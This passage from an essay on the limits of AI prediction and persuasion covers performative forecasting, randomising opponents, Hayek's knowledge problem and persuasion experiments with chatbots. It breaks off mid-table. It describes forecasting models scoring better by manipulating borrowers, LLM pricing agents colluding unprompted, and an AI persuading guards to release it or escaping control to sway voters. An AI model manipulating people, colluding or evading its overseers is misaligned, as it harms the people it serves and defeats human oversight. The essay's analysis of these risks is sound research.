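Cassi's system now does something similar. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information on them and has several models make forecasts, which another model combines. Sotala was therefore right about a method that would bring machines to expert level. It is less clear whether the method will take them further. His comparison shows that ordinary forecasters in 2011 were far from the ceiling, which is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about trained people. Extra variables help only if they carry information about the outcome. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a model with four variables did almost as well as models that could draw on nearly 13,000.

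### Forecasts years ahead

Nearly all of these results concern events weeks or months away. There is much less evidence on forecasts years ahead, which people usually have in mind when they imagine a machine that foresees everything.

Tetlock's earlier research followed 284 experts who made forecasts about politics and economics over roughly two decades. On average they did only slightly better than chance, and generally worse than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. Their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Later work by Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-changing topics, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. How far ahead experts can forecast therefore depends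 on the subject.

Few long-range forecasts have been scored. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the questions. Superforecasters and subject experts did equally well, and much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The most important questions were about the rest of the century, and nobody can score those yet.

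ForecastBench won't soon show how well AI forecasts events a decade ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that the benchmark's questions look between a week and ten years ahead. ForecastBench began in 2024, so the first ten-year answers will arrive in 2034, when the models that made those forecasts will be long out of date.

A quicker method is to ask a model about events that have already happened but that it hasn't read about. However, the answers can leak to the model, for instance when a search engine gives an old date to a page that somebody has since updated. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reviews several claims that AI had matched superforecasters and finds that the evidence didn't rule out leaks or luck. A model trained only on text from before 2010 would avoid such leaks and could be tested fairly on events in 2020, but it would have far less to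 learn from than current models.

Long forecasts are also hard because uncertainty builds up along a chain of events. Suppose a plan needs ten independent steps to succeed and each has a 90 percent chance. The chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

A plan with many steps can be likely to fail even when each step is very likely to succeed. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, the whole plan has about a 60 percent chance. Reaching 90 percent overall would require about 99 percent for each step. A superintelligence would face the same arithmetic, although it might choose steps with better odds.

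The 35 percent figure assumes the ten steps are independent. If the same conditions favour all ten, the chance that they all succeed could be as high as 90 percent. The 35 percent figure also covers only one path. If five independent paths lead to the same result, each with a 35 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent. A forecaster could then be fairly confident of the result without knowing which path will lead to it.

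## What happens when the predicted react

A hurricane follows the same path whatever the weather service announces, but voters, traders and drivers may change their plans when they hear a forecast. A prediction that changes the outcome it is about is called reflexive. It can fulfil itself, as when depositors hear that their bank will fail and rush to withdraw their money, or defeat itself, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and take another.

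In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people react to them. If a forecaster changes the forecast to allow for that reaction, people react to the new forecast, and so on without end.

### Forecasts that come true when announced

Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections. As the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, all three argued that a forecaster can in principle find a forecast that matches the outcome it causes.

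Let $p$ be the announced chance that a candidate wins, and let $f(p)$ be the actual chance once voters have heard the announcement. Suppose that

$$f(p) = 0.4 + 0.3p.$$

If the forecaster announces 50 percent, the chance becomes 55 percent. If the forecaster announces 55 percent, the chance becomes 56.5 percent. An announced forecast $p$ matches the resulting chance when $p = 0.4 + 0.3p$, so $p = 0.4/0.7$, or about 57.1 percent.

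Such a forecast exists whenever $f$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a graph, $f$ can't start below 0 or end above 1, so its unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal line where $f(p) = p$. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to many quantities at once.

The argument also covers forecasts that defeat themselves. In one model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), a confident forecast pulls the true chance towards 50 percent, for instance because supporters of the expected winner stay at home. Under the model's formula, a candidate who would otherwise have an 80 percent chance of winning drops to about 69 percent if the forecaster announces 80. If the forecaster announces about 73 percent instead, the forecast matches the true chance.

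The forecaster doesn't have to find this number by trial and error. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, corrected the philosopher Roger Buck, who had thought their theorem was about a series of adjusted forecasts that settles down. The series may never settle. If $f(p) = 1 - p$, a forecaster who starts at 20 percent and keeps adjusting will alternate between 20 and 80 percent forever, but one who knows $f$ can announce 50 percent immediately and be right.

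Knowing $f$ is the hard part. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster must know how people react and how far they believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that nobody can find. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think the theorem seldom applies because continuous reactions are unrealistic. For example, if a school gives extra help to every student whose score falls below a cut-off, a tiny change in a student's score can determine whether that student gets help. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) nevertheless holds that most self-defeating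 cases have at least one correct forecast.

### The contrarian

Suppose a contrarian hears a forecast of the probability that they will go to a party, then stays at home if it is above 50 percent and goes otherwise. The function $f$ jumps from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, so no announced forecast is right. A forecast of 90 percent gets a Brier score of 0.81. The best possible forecast is 50 percent, which scores 0.25, the same as for a coin toss. Laplace's demon would do no better if it had to announce its forecast, even though it would know how the contrarian would respond to every number.

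A forecaster can still pass a weaker test, being right on average, by choosing at random between 49 and 51 percent. The contrarian goes after hearing 49 and stays at home after hearing 51, so they go about half the time, which matches the average forecast of 50 percent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can learn such forecasts efficiently from experience, without knowing how people react and even if a small change in the forecast changes their reactions abruptly. The error on this test shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as many observations cut it to a tenth. But forecasts that pass can still be useless. These have an average squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent.

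If the forecaster keeps the forecast secret, the contrarian has nothing to contradict and is no harder to predict than anyone else.

The contrarian is also easy to steer. A predictor that wants them to stay at home only has to announce that they will go. The forecast will be wrong, but the predictor will get what it wanted. Palacio-Vera describes a similar possibility when people copy what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. A forecaster that knew exactly how far people trusted its announcements could publish a false forecast while privately holding a correct one. So people can be manipulated even when public forecasts of their behavior fail.

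Acting on a secret forecast can make it wrong, because other people may notice the action or the action may itself change the outcome. This limits how much anyone can do with such a forecast. A trader who secretly expects a share to rise will push up its price by buying it. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund kept its methods secret and, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, earned about 66 percent a year before fees over three decades. But the firm limited the fund to around 10 billion dollars, because larger trades would have moved prices too much.

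### Forecasts that make people more predictable

A forecaster can also benefit from people's reactions. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, introduced a framework for predictions that influence what they predict. A forecasting model is *stable* if, once people have reacted to it, no other model would do better on the resulting data. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest error of all models when each is tested on people who have reacted to that model.

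In the election example, the stable forecast is 57.1 percent. The expected Brier score for any forecast $p$ is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))p^2 = 0.4 - 0.5p + 0.4p^2,$$

which is lowest when $p$ is 62.5 percent. This announcement raises the candidate's chance to 58.75 percent, so the forecast is nearly four points too high. It scores slightly better anyway, because the election is now further from a coin toss. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never the one that comes true.

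The gain grows with the strength of the reaction:

| How people react | Forecast that comes true | Its Brier score | Best-scoring forecast | Its Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly self-fulfilling, $f(p) = 0.4 + 0.3p$ | 57.1% | 0.245 | 62.5% | 0.244 |
| Strongly self-fulfilling, $f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$ | 50% | 0.25 | 0% or 100% | 0.10 |
| Contrarian | None | None | 50% | 0.25 |

In the second row, the only forecast that comes true, 50 percent, has the worst score. A forecaster who starts at 60 percent and keeps correcting the forecast to match the results moves to 58, then 56.4, and eventually 50. Announcing a certain win gives the candidate a 90 percent chance of winning. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar case, where methods that search for a stable model end up with the worst possible one.

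This way of scoring well can hurt people. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) describes a lender whose model affects whether two groups of borrowers repay. Suppose that 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other would normally repay, but a low score raises a borrower's interest rate and makes repayment harder, while a high score does the reverse. If this effect is as strong as in the first row of the table, the forecasts that come true are about 64 and 36 percent. The best-scoring forecasts are 75 and 25 percent, which lead to actual repayment rates of 67.5 and 32.5 percent. The lender's forecasts score better partly because more borrowers in the weaker group default.

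An AI could end up manipulating people even if its only goal were accuracy, depending on its training. A model that learns from questions about past events can't become more accurate by manipulating people, because its answers can't change what happened. The incentive to manipulate appears when a model learns from the results of forecasts that people have heard or acted on.

### Opponents who randomise

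In the game of matching pennies, a predictor and an opponent each secretly choose heads or tails. The predictor wins a penny from the opponent if the choices match and loses one if they don't. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, the predictor will win half the rounds on average, however intelligent it is. If the opponent has habits that let the predictor guess right 60 percent of the time, the predictor will gain about 20 pennies every 100 rounds.

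Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, illustrated the problem with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train to Dover, from where he can escape abroad, and the only stop on the way is Canterbury. Moriarty has to guess where Holmes will get off. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave each result a value and calculated that Holmes should choose at random, with a 60 percent probability of getting off at Canterbury. Moriarty then gains nothing from understanding how Holmes thinks. But randomising doesn't make Holmes safe, because Moriarty still catches him 48 percent of the time if he also plays his best strategy.

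People are poor at randomising in their heads. They tend to switch between options too often, because long runs of the same choice don't feel random. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a simple machine that detected such patterns, and it won about 53 percent of nearly 10,000 rounds of matching pennies against people. Experts do better in games they know well. A study of tennis matches at Wimbledon found that servers won points at about the same rate whichever side they served to, as game theory predicts for optimal play, though they still switched sides too often. Professional footballers taking penalties seem to randomise almost perfectly.

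Anyone can avoid this weakness by using dice or a random number generator, as long as the predictor can't see or influence the result before it matters. Institutions can do this routinely. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program that randomised checkpoints and dog patrols, giving more weight to the more important targets.

But randomising often means accepting a worse option. A commuter who picks a route at random will often take a slow one, and a company can't sensibly choose its suppliers by tossing a coin. People also won't randomise unless they know they are in a contest. Most everyday behaviour would therefore remain as predictable to a superintelligence as before. Randomising would be most useful in repeated contests between alert opponents with several options of similar value, such as military patrols or tax audits.

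### When several AIs predict each other

A superintelligence might face other capable AIs, which could randomise perfectly and make their own predictions. As explained earlier, two machines can't both predict each other perfectly. Each would have to model the other's model of itself, and so on, and in practice would have to stop somewhere.

An AI can play a game well without predicting what each opponent will do. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, mainly by calculating a strategy that was very hard to exploit. If two programs like this played each other, neither would gain much from predicting the other well.

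Mutual prediction can also help AIs cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) studies programs that can inspect each other. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both can find this proof, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. Their prediction is self-fulfilling, because proving that they will cooperate leads them to do so. Programs that can only estimate what the other will do may be able to cooperate in a similar way.

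Cooperation between AIs isn't always good for everyone else. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) collects several examples. In one, pricing agents based on language models settled on prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, although nobody had told them to collude. An outsider might find such agents easy to predict once they had settled, but would find it harder to predict which arrangement they would reach.

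### Whether prediction can replace participation

Trivedi and colleagues argue that most AI research is "solipsistic" because it treats the world as a fixed source of data. Researchers assume that the environment won't change in response to the system, that the future will resemble the training data, and that other agents are just things to predict. Even if perfected, this approach would produce an AI that could anticipate everything except how the world responds to the AI's deployment.

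Such a system would tend to undermine itself, because the more aggressively it exploited a pattern in people's past behaviour, the more reason they would have to change it. For example, if a tax agency's algorithm audits everyone who claims a certain deduction, accountants will switch to a different one. Trivedi and colleagues prove that a system can get better on past data while getting worse in use. However, their proof assumes that people's reactions harm the system and are strong enough to outweigh the direct benefit, and it doesn't establish how often this happens.

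Trivedi and colleagues give two separate reasons why predicting the reactions too wouldn't be enough, even if an AI were capable of it.

One objection is that the predictions would fail because deploying a very capable AI creates situations that have never existed, people react to being modelled, and the number of possible combinations of reactions grows very quickly. Proponents of this objection point to financial markets, where decades of better models haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts. This is good evidence against omniscience but weaker evidence against an AI predicting better than people do. Markets are hard to predict largely because many skilled traders compete to remove any pattern, and the Medallion fund's record shows that one fund can stay ahead of the rest for a long time.

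The other reason would apply even if the predictions were perfect. In an open society, people expect to be able to challenge important decisions, contribute what they know and disagree about values. An AI that correctly predicted the result of a public debate and imposed it would still have denied people the debate. This is a strong argument about how AI *should* make decisions, but it would stop only an AI that cared about legitimacy or depended on people who did.

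Genewein and colleagues respond briefly in their DeepMind report, which shares an author, Joel Leibo, with the other paper. They argue that the measure of intelligence AIXI maximises covers all computable tasks, including those with changing environments and those that require cooperation, so maximising it doesn't in principle lead to solipsistic superintelligence. They agree that avoiding this outcome in practice is an important problem, and think it will probably require training and testing methods that go beyond today's mostly static tasks.

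This reply answers the claim that solipsism is built into the idea of superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could predict how everyone would react. An agent can do as well as possible across all tasks and still do badly at some of them. For example, even an ideal agent would guess the toss of a fair coin correctly only half the time.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people who know their own circumstances. Prices let people use this knowledge without sharing it directly. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know about the closure.

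Hayek later argued that competition also creates knowledge. A shopkeeper can't know how many people will buy a new product until it is on sale, and the customers may not know either. A planner couldn't collect this information in advance because it wouldn't exist yet.

AI weakens the argument about scattered knowledge more than the one about knowledge that doesn't exist yet. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can record and process a lot of local knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, which could move decisions towards larger, more centralised organisations. An AI that talked to every worker in a company would know far more about it than any manager does.

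But people have reasons to mislead a planner. A factory manager who expects the planner to cut every request will ask for more steel than the factory needs. The planner then has to predict how managers will respond to its rules, which is the same problem of reflexive prediction. If the managers also have capable AIs, the economy the planner is trying to model becomes more complex.

Trivedi and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that people form their preferences partly by interacting with each other and with the system itself, which supports Hayek's later argument. An AI could try to get around this by simulating how people would choose, but the best simulations of individuals described earlier did no better than an average when real money was at stake. Better models may narrow this gap.

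A superintelligence could also use markets instead of replacing them. It could offer a product at different prices in different towns and learn within days what people would pay. But if it traded on a large scale, it would also have to predict the effects of its own trades.

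## How far AI can persuade and manipulate people

A machine that couldn't predict exactly how people would react might still change what they do by talking to them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" an AI might have, along with others such as hacking and strategic planning. He thought an AI with this superpower could recruit human supporters, talk its guards into releasing it, and persuade governments to adopt its plans.

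Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They argued that people are already close to the limit in persuasion, as in forecasting.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation means influencing someone by deceiving them or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. Most experiments measure persuasion, because researchers can't ethically trick volunteers into harming themselves.

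### What one conversation does to opinions

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. Follow-up work found that the effect depended on facts and evidence and was about as large when people thought they were talking to a human expert. But a study from January 2026 found that GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase.

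Hause Lin and colleagues then tested chatbots during election campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but that figure measures votes rather than support, and someone who moves from 20 to 23 on the scale will probably still vote the same way.

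The effects were larger outside the presidential race. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, probably because few had firm views on it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that these shifts occurred even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

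The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 91,000 conversations in which British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Each conversation lasted about nine minutes. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points compared with a control group. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

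### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for a position on one of ten British policy questions, typically for about 14 minutes. The table shows how far participants' opinions moved compared with those of people who had a neutral chat.

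| Persuaders | Experience and preparation | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations, and a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the topics and spent about 8 paid hours researching them | 8.3 |
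| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to argue with information | About 12.9 |

All the experts could win prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching didn't improve the debaters' results by a statistically significant amount, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points when both took part in the same experiment. In the first two experiments, the best individual's estimated effect was 4 points below AI's. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with humans, depending on the persuaders' group.

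The canvassers, tournament winners and debaters had very different backgrounds, but their results were all within 3 points of each other. Without the AI's results, this could easily have looked like a natural limit on human persuasion. AI Futures Project had warned against that inference in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argued that someone who had only seen their own village couldn't have predicted a speaker as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan, so the best persuader seen so far is a poor guide to what is possible.

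The contest left out much of what makes such speakers persuasive, including their voice, presence and reputation. People may do better face to face, or with friends who already trust them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention evidence that adding video to political messages helps only a little, but they did not test experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians.

### Why AI is more persuasive

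AI's main advantage in these experiments seems to be how much information it can provide in a short time. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

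That is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Shorter, slower messages also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, and a long list of arguments may make a case look strong simply because it is long. Still, the result fits the earlier research. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the models succeeded because they made so many claims in support of their side, and that they weren't "masters of psychological manipulation".

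The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared several other possible causes:

- **Model size.** Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- **Post-training**, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from its main body of text. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this way were 3.5 points apart.
- **Instructions.** Telling models to focus on information raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.
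- **Selecting replies.** Using a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a much larger commercial model.

Most of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent. The errors seem to have been a side effect, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. In Scientific American, Rand attributed the errors to models eventually running out of true claims when asked for more and more evidence.

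If AI persuades by making many claims, its advantage should have a limit. Raising the number of claims from 12 to 37 added about 4 points, and the relationship was roughly logarithmic, so another 4 points would take about 110 claims. At the same length per claim, that would be about 5,700 words, or 24 minutes of reading. Few people would read that much, so a much more persuasive AI would probably need better arguments or a different method.

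### Does it help to know the individual?

Most experiments have found that AI models become only slightly more persuasive when they learn more about their target, whereas the picture of an all-knowing manipulator assumes a large gain. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and for some methods also nine facts such as age and party. This made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method added as much as one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no detectable benefit from tailoring GPT-4's messages to individuals. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

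The main evidence on the other side is from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their experiment, 900 people had short online debates with GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the opponent also saw the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with its position by 81 percent compared with a human opponent who lacked it. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 in $1.81/2.81$, or about 64 percent, of cases. The average difference was 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 9 percent of the scale's length. Without the information, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than people, and having it did not make human debaters more persuasive.

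This result is much less certain than those from larger studies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in odds runs from 26 to 161 percent, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was only just significant (p = 0.04). Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't gain an advantage by writing more. Choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one.

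None of these experiments tested a model that had detailed information about the person it was trying to persuade. As the simulated survey respondents showed, basic facts about a person do little to predict how they will answer a question, so the models had little useful information. An assistant that had read years of someone's private messages would have far more, and nobody seems to have measured how persuasive it would be. Even the models without personal data could adapt to what people said during the conversation, which may already provide much of the benefit of tailoring arguments to a person.

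### From opinions to actions

*AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes an essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor object that many persuasion tests only ask people whether they believe something. People lose nothing by changing an answer on a survey. Other tests ask them to give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity voluntarily.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured real actions by asking British adults to sign genuine petitions, which required their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Each of the eight approaches compared in the second experiment raised the share by between 16 and 24 points.

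Across 15 versions of the first experiment, how much the AI changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to how many extra petition signatures it produced (the correlation was 0.05). Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. So the AI mostly got people to act on views they already held, which is very different from getting them to act against their own interests.

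The 2026 contest with experts also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence. That is a big difference in skill, but the sums are tiny and the cause is a good one.

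*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing manipulation. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while a partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. People who worked alone got 70 percent right. This fell to 62 percent when a human partner argued for the wrong answer, and to 55 percent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. However, the human persuaders were ordinary online workers with a bonus to earn, not experts, and participants lost little money by answering wrongly.

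*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction baseless and says events are already falsifying it. This goes too far, because the main experiment it cites, by Salvi and colleagues, measured opinions, while the prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests. Nobody has compared AI with trained people at doing that, and ethics committees probably wouldn't allow it. However, the contest with experts clearly undermines the reason for the prediction, because it showed that trained people are not near the limit of persuasion in text.

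The same essay mentions people who died by suicide, and a man who planned an assassination, after long conversations with chatbots. We can't know from these cases what would have happened without the chatbots. But they involved weeks of contact and people who may have been unusually vulnerable, and most experiments include neither.

### Months of contact

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their contest. For most of those who had discussed policy questions, about ten months had passed. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

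One conversation therefore doesn't change most people's minds for long, but an assistant can talk to someone every day. Suppose that a conversation once a month moves someone by 10 points, and that 40 percent of any accumulated shift survives each month. The total would level off at

$$\frac{10}{1-0.4} \approx 17 \text{ points}.$$

Nobody has tested whether effects add up across conversations. Later conversations might have less effect because the AI has already used its best arguments, or more because the person has come to trust it. The closest evidence is a 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT researchers in which nearly 1,000 people used a chatbot for four weeks, but it measured loneliness and emotional dependence, not persuasion.

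Repeated contact can also expose a manipulator. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed 61 percent of its later suggestions, down from 73 percent. A machine that planned to deceive someone for months would do better to be honest nearly all the time, which would limit how often it could deceive them.

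### One target and millions

Bostrom's example of an AI that persuades its guards to let it out involves a single, well-prepared target. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky played the AI in five text conversations and persuaded three of the people playing the guard to let him out. This is weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade a real guard, because the stakes were small, Yudkowsky is human, and he never released the transcripts. The later experiments measure averages over many people, so they also provide little evidence about whether a machine could persuade one particular person.

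The main difficulty in persuading millions of people is getting them to listen. If 2 percent of voters talk with a campaign's chatbot and each moves by 3 points, the average across the electorate moves by only 0.06 points. Participants in these experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that few people would choose to argue politics at length with a chatbot. Opposing campaigns can also use AI, so their efforts may partly cancel out.

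Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose assistants every week, sometimes about politics. If half of all voters used an assistant that moved each of them by 3 points in the same direction, the average would shift by 1.5 points, enough to decide a close election. The company that controlled the assistant, or an AI that had escaped the company's control, would already have an audience. A bias this widespread might be hard to hide, though, because anyone could question the assistant and publish the answers.

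An AI with access to many people may also need to persuade only a few of them. If one person in 10,000 would agree to a request, an AI that asked a million people would find about 100 helpers. However, if one in 100 of the others reported the request, there would be about 10,000 reports. Access to millions is therefore much more useful for requests that seem harmless than for ones that would alarm people.

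### How well people defend themselves

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most people think. If listeners usually lost out by believing what others told them, they would have stopped listening, and human communication could not have evolved. He thinks people therefore developed "open vigilance". They compare new claims with what they already believe, judge the arguments, and track who has been reliable. In his view, propaganda and advertising mostly fail, or succeed by telling people what they were already inclined to accept.

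The AI experiments support parts of this. People responded to evidence more than to emotional appeals, and the quiz takers became warier of a partner they had caught out. In the contest with experts, AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Mercier could also say that vigilant listeners should change their minds when someone gives them reasons.

But vigilance works badly when people can't check what they hear. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated only 0.05 with their feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. Open vigilance evolved for conversations with other people, who can't produce dozens of plausible claims in a few minutes. Labelling messages as AI-generated has also not been found to make them less persuasive.

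I think Mercier's argument is still a good reason to doubt that any machine could talk most people into anything. People have more reason to check a claim before giving away their savings than before answering a survey, and they can ask someone else or leave the conversation. These defenses are much weaker against an assistant that people rely on and that is nearly always right.

### How developers test for manipulation

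AI developers have disagreed about whether to count persuasion among the most serious dangers they test for. OpenAI included it in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and the following year rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion in text. In the testing for that rating, GPT-4o's political messages were more persuasive than professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of capabilities the framework tracks, and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and other policies.

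Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold for this risk if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers who sign it must assess.

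In 2026 Google DeepMind published tests of AI manipulation with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative methods and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. More frequent use of these methods didn't reliably lead to more change, so counting manipulative messages isn't enough to show how dangerous a model is. The results also varied between topics and countries, so a model that passes in one setting may not be safe in another.

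Tests like these still use volunteers, small stakes and short conversations, so they can't directly show whether a model could cause severe harm over months of contact. Developers' safeguards also can't control models that other people modify. The small open model that became as persuasive as a commercial one needed only a second model, trained on past conversations, to choose its replies. Partly for this reason, the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the contest with experts, does not release most of the transcripts.

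## Steering events without foreseeing them

An assistant that talks to someone every day can see how each attempt to persuade them went and adjust the next one. Engineers call this feedback control. Drivers use it to keep a car in its lane for hours without predicting gusts of wind. Chaos mainly limits long-range forecasts, which feedback control replaces with many short ones.

### Correcting an error that grows fivefold

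Suppose a machine has to hold an object at a fixed point, and any deviation from that point grows fivefold at each step, as errors do with each bounce of the idealised pinball. If $x_n$ is the deviation at step $n$ and $u_n$ is the machine's push, then

$$x_{n+1} = 5x_n + u_n.$$

The machine can measure the deviation to within 0.1 mm. At each step it pushes the object by five times the measured deviation, in the opposite direction. If the measurement were perfect, this push would return the object to the point, but an error of 0.1 mm leaves it 0.5 mm away. The machine then measures again, and the error in the previous measurement no longer matters.

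| Step | Deviation without correction, starting from 0.1 mm | Largest deviation with correction at every step |
|---|---|---|
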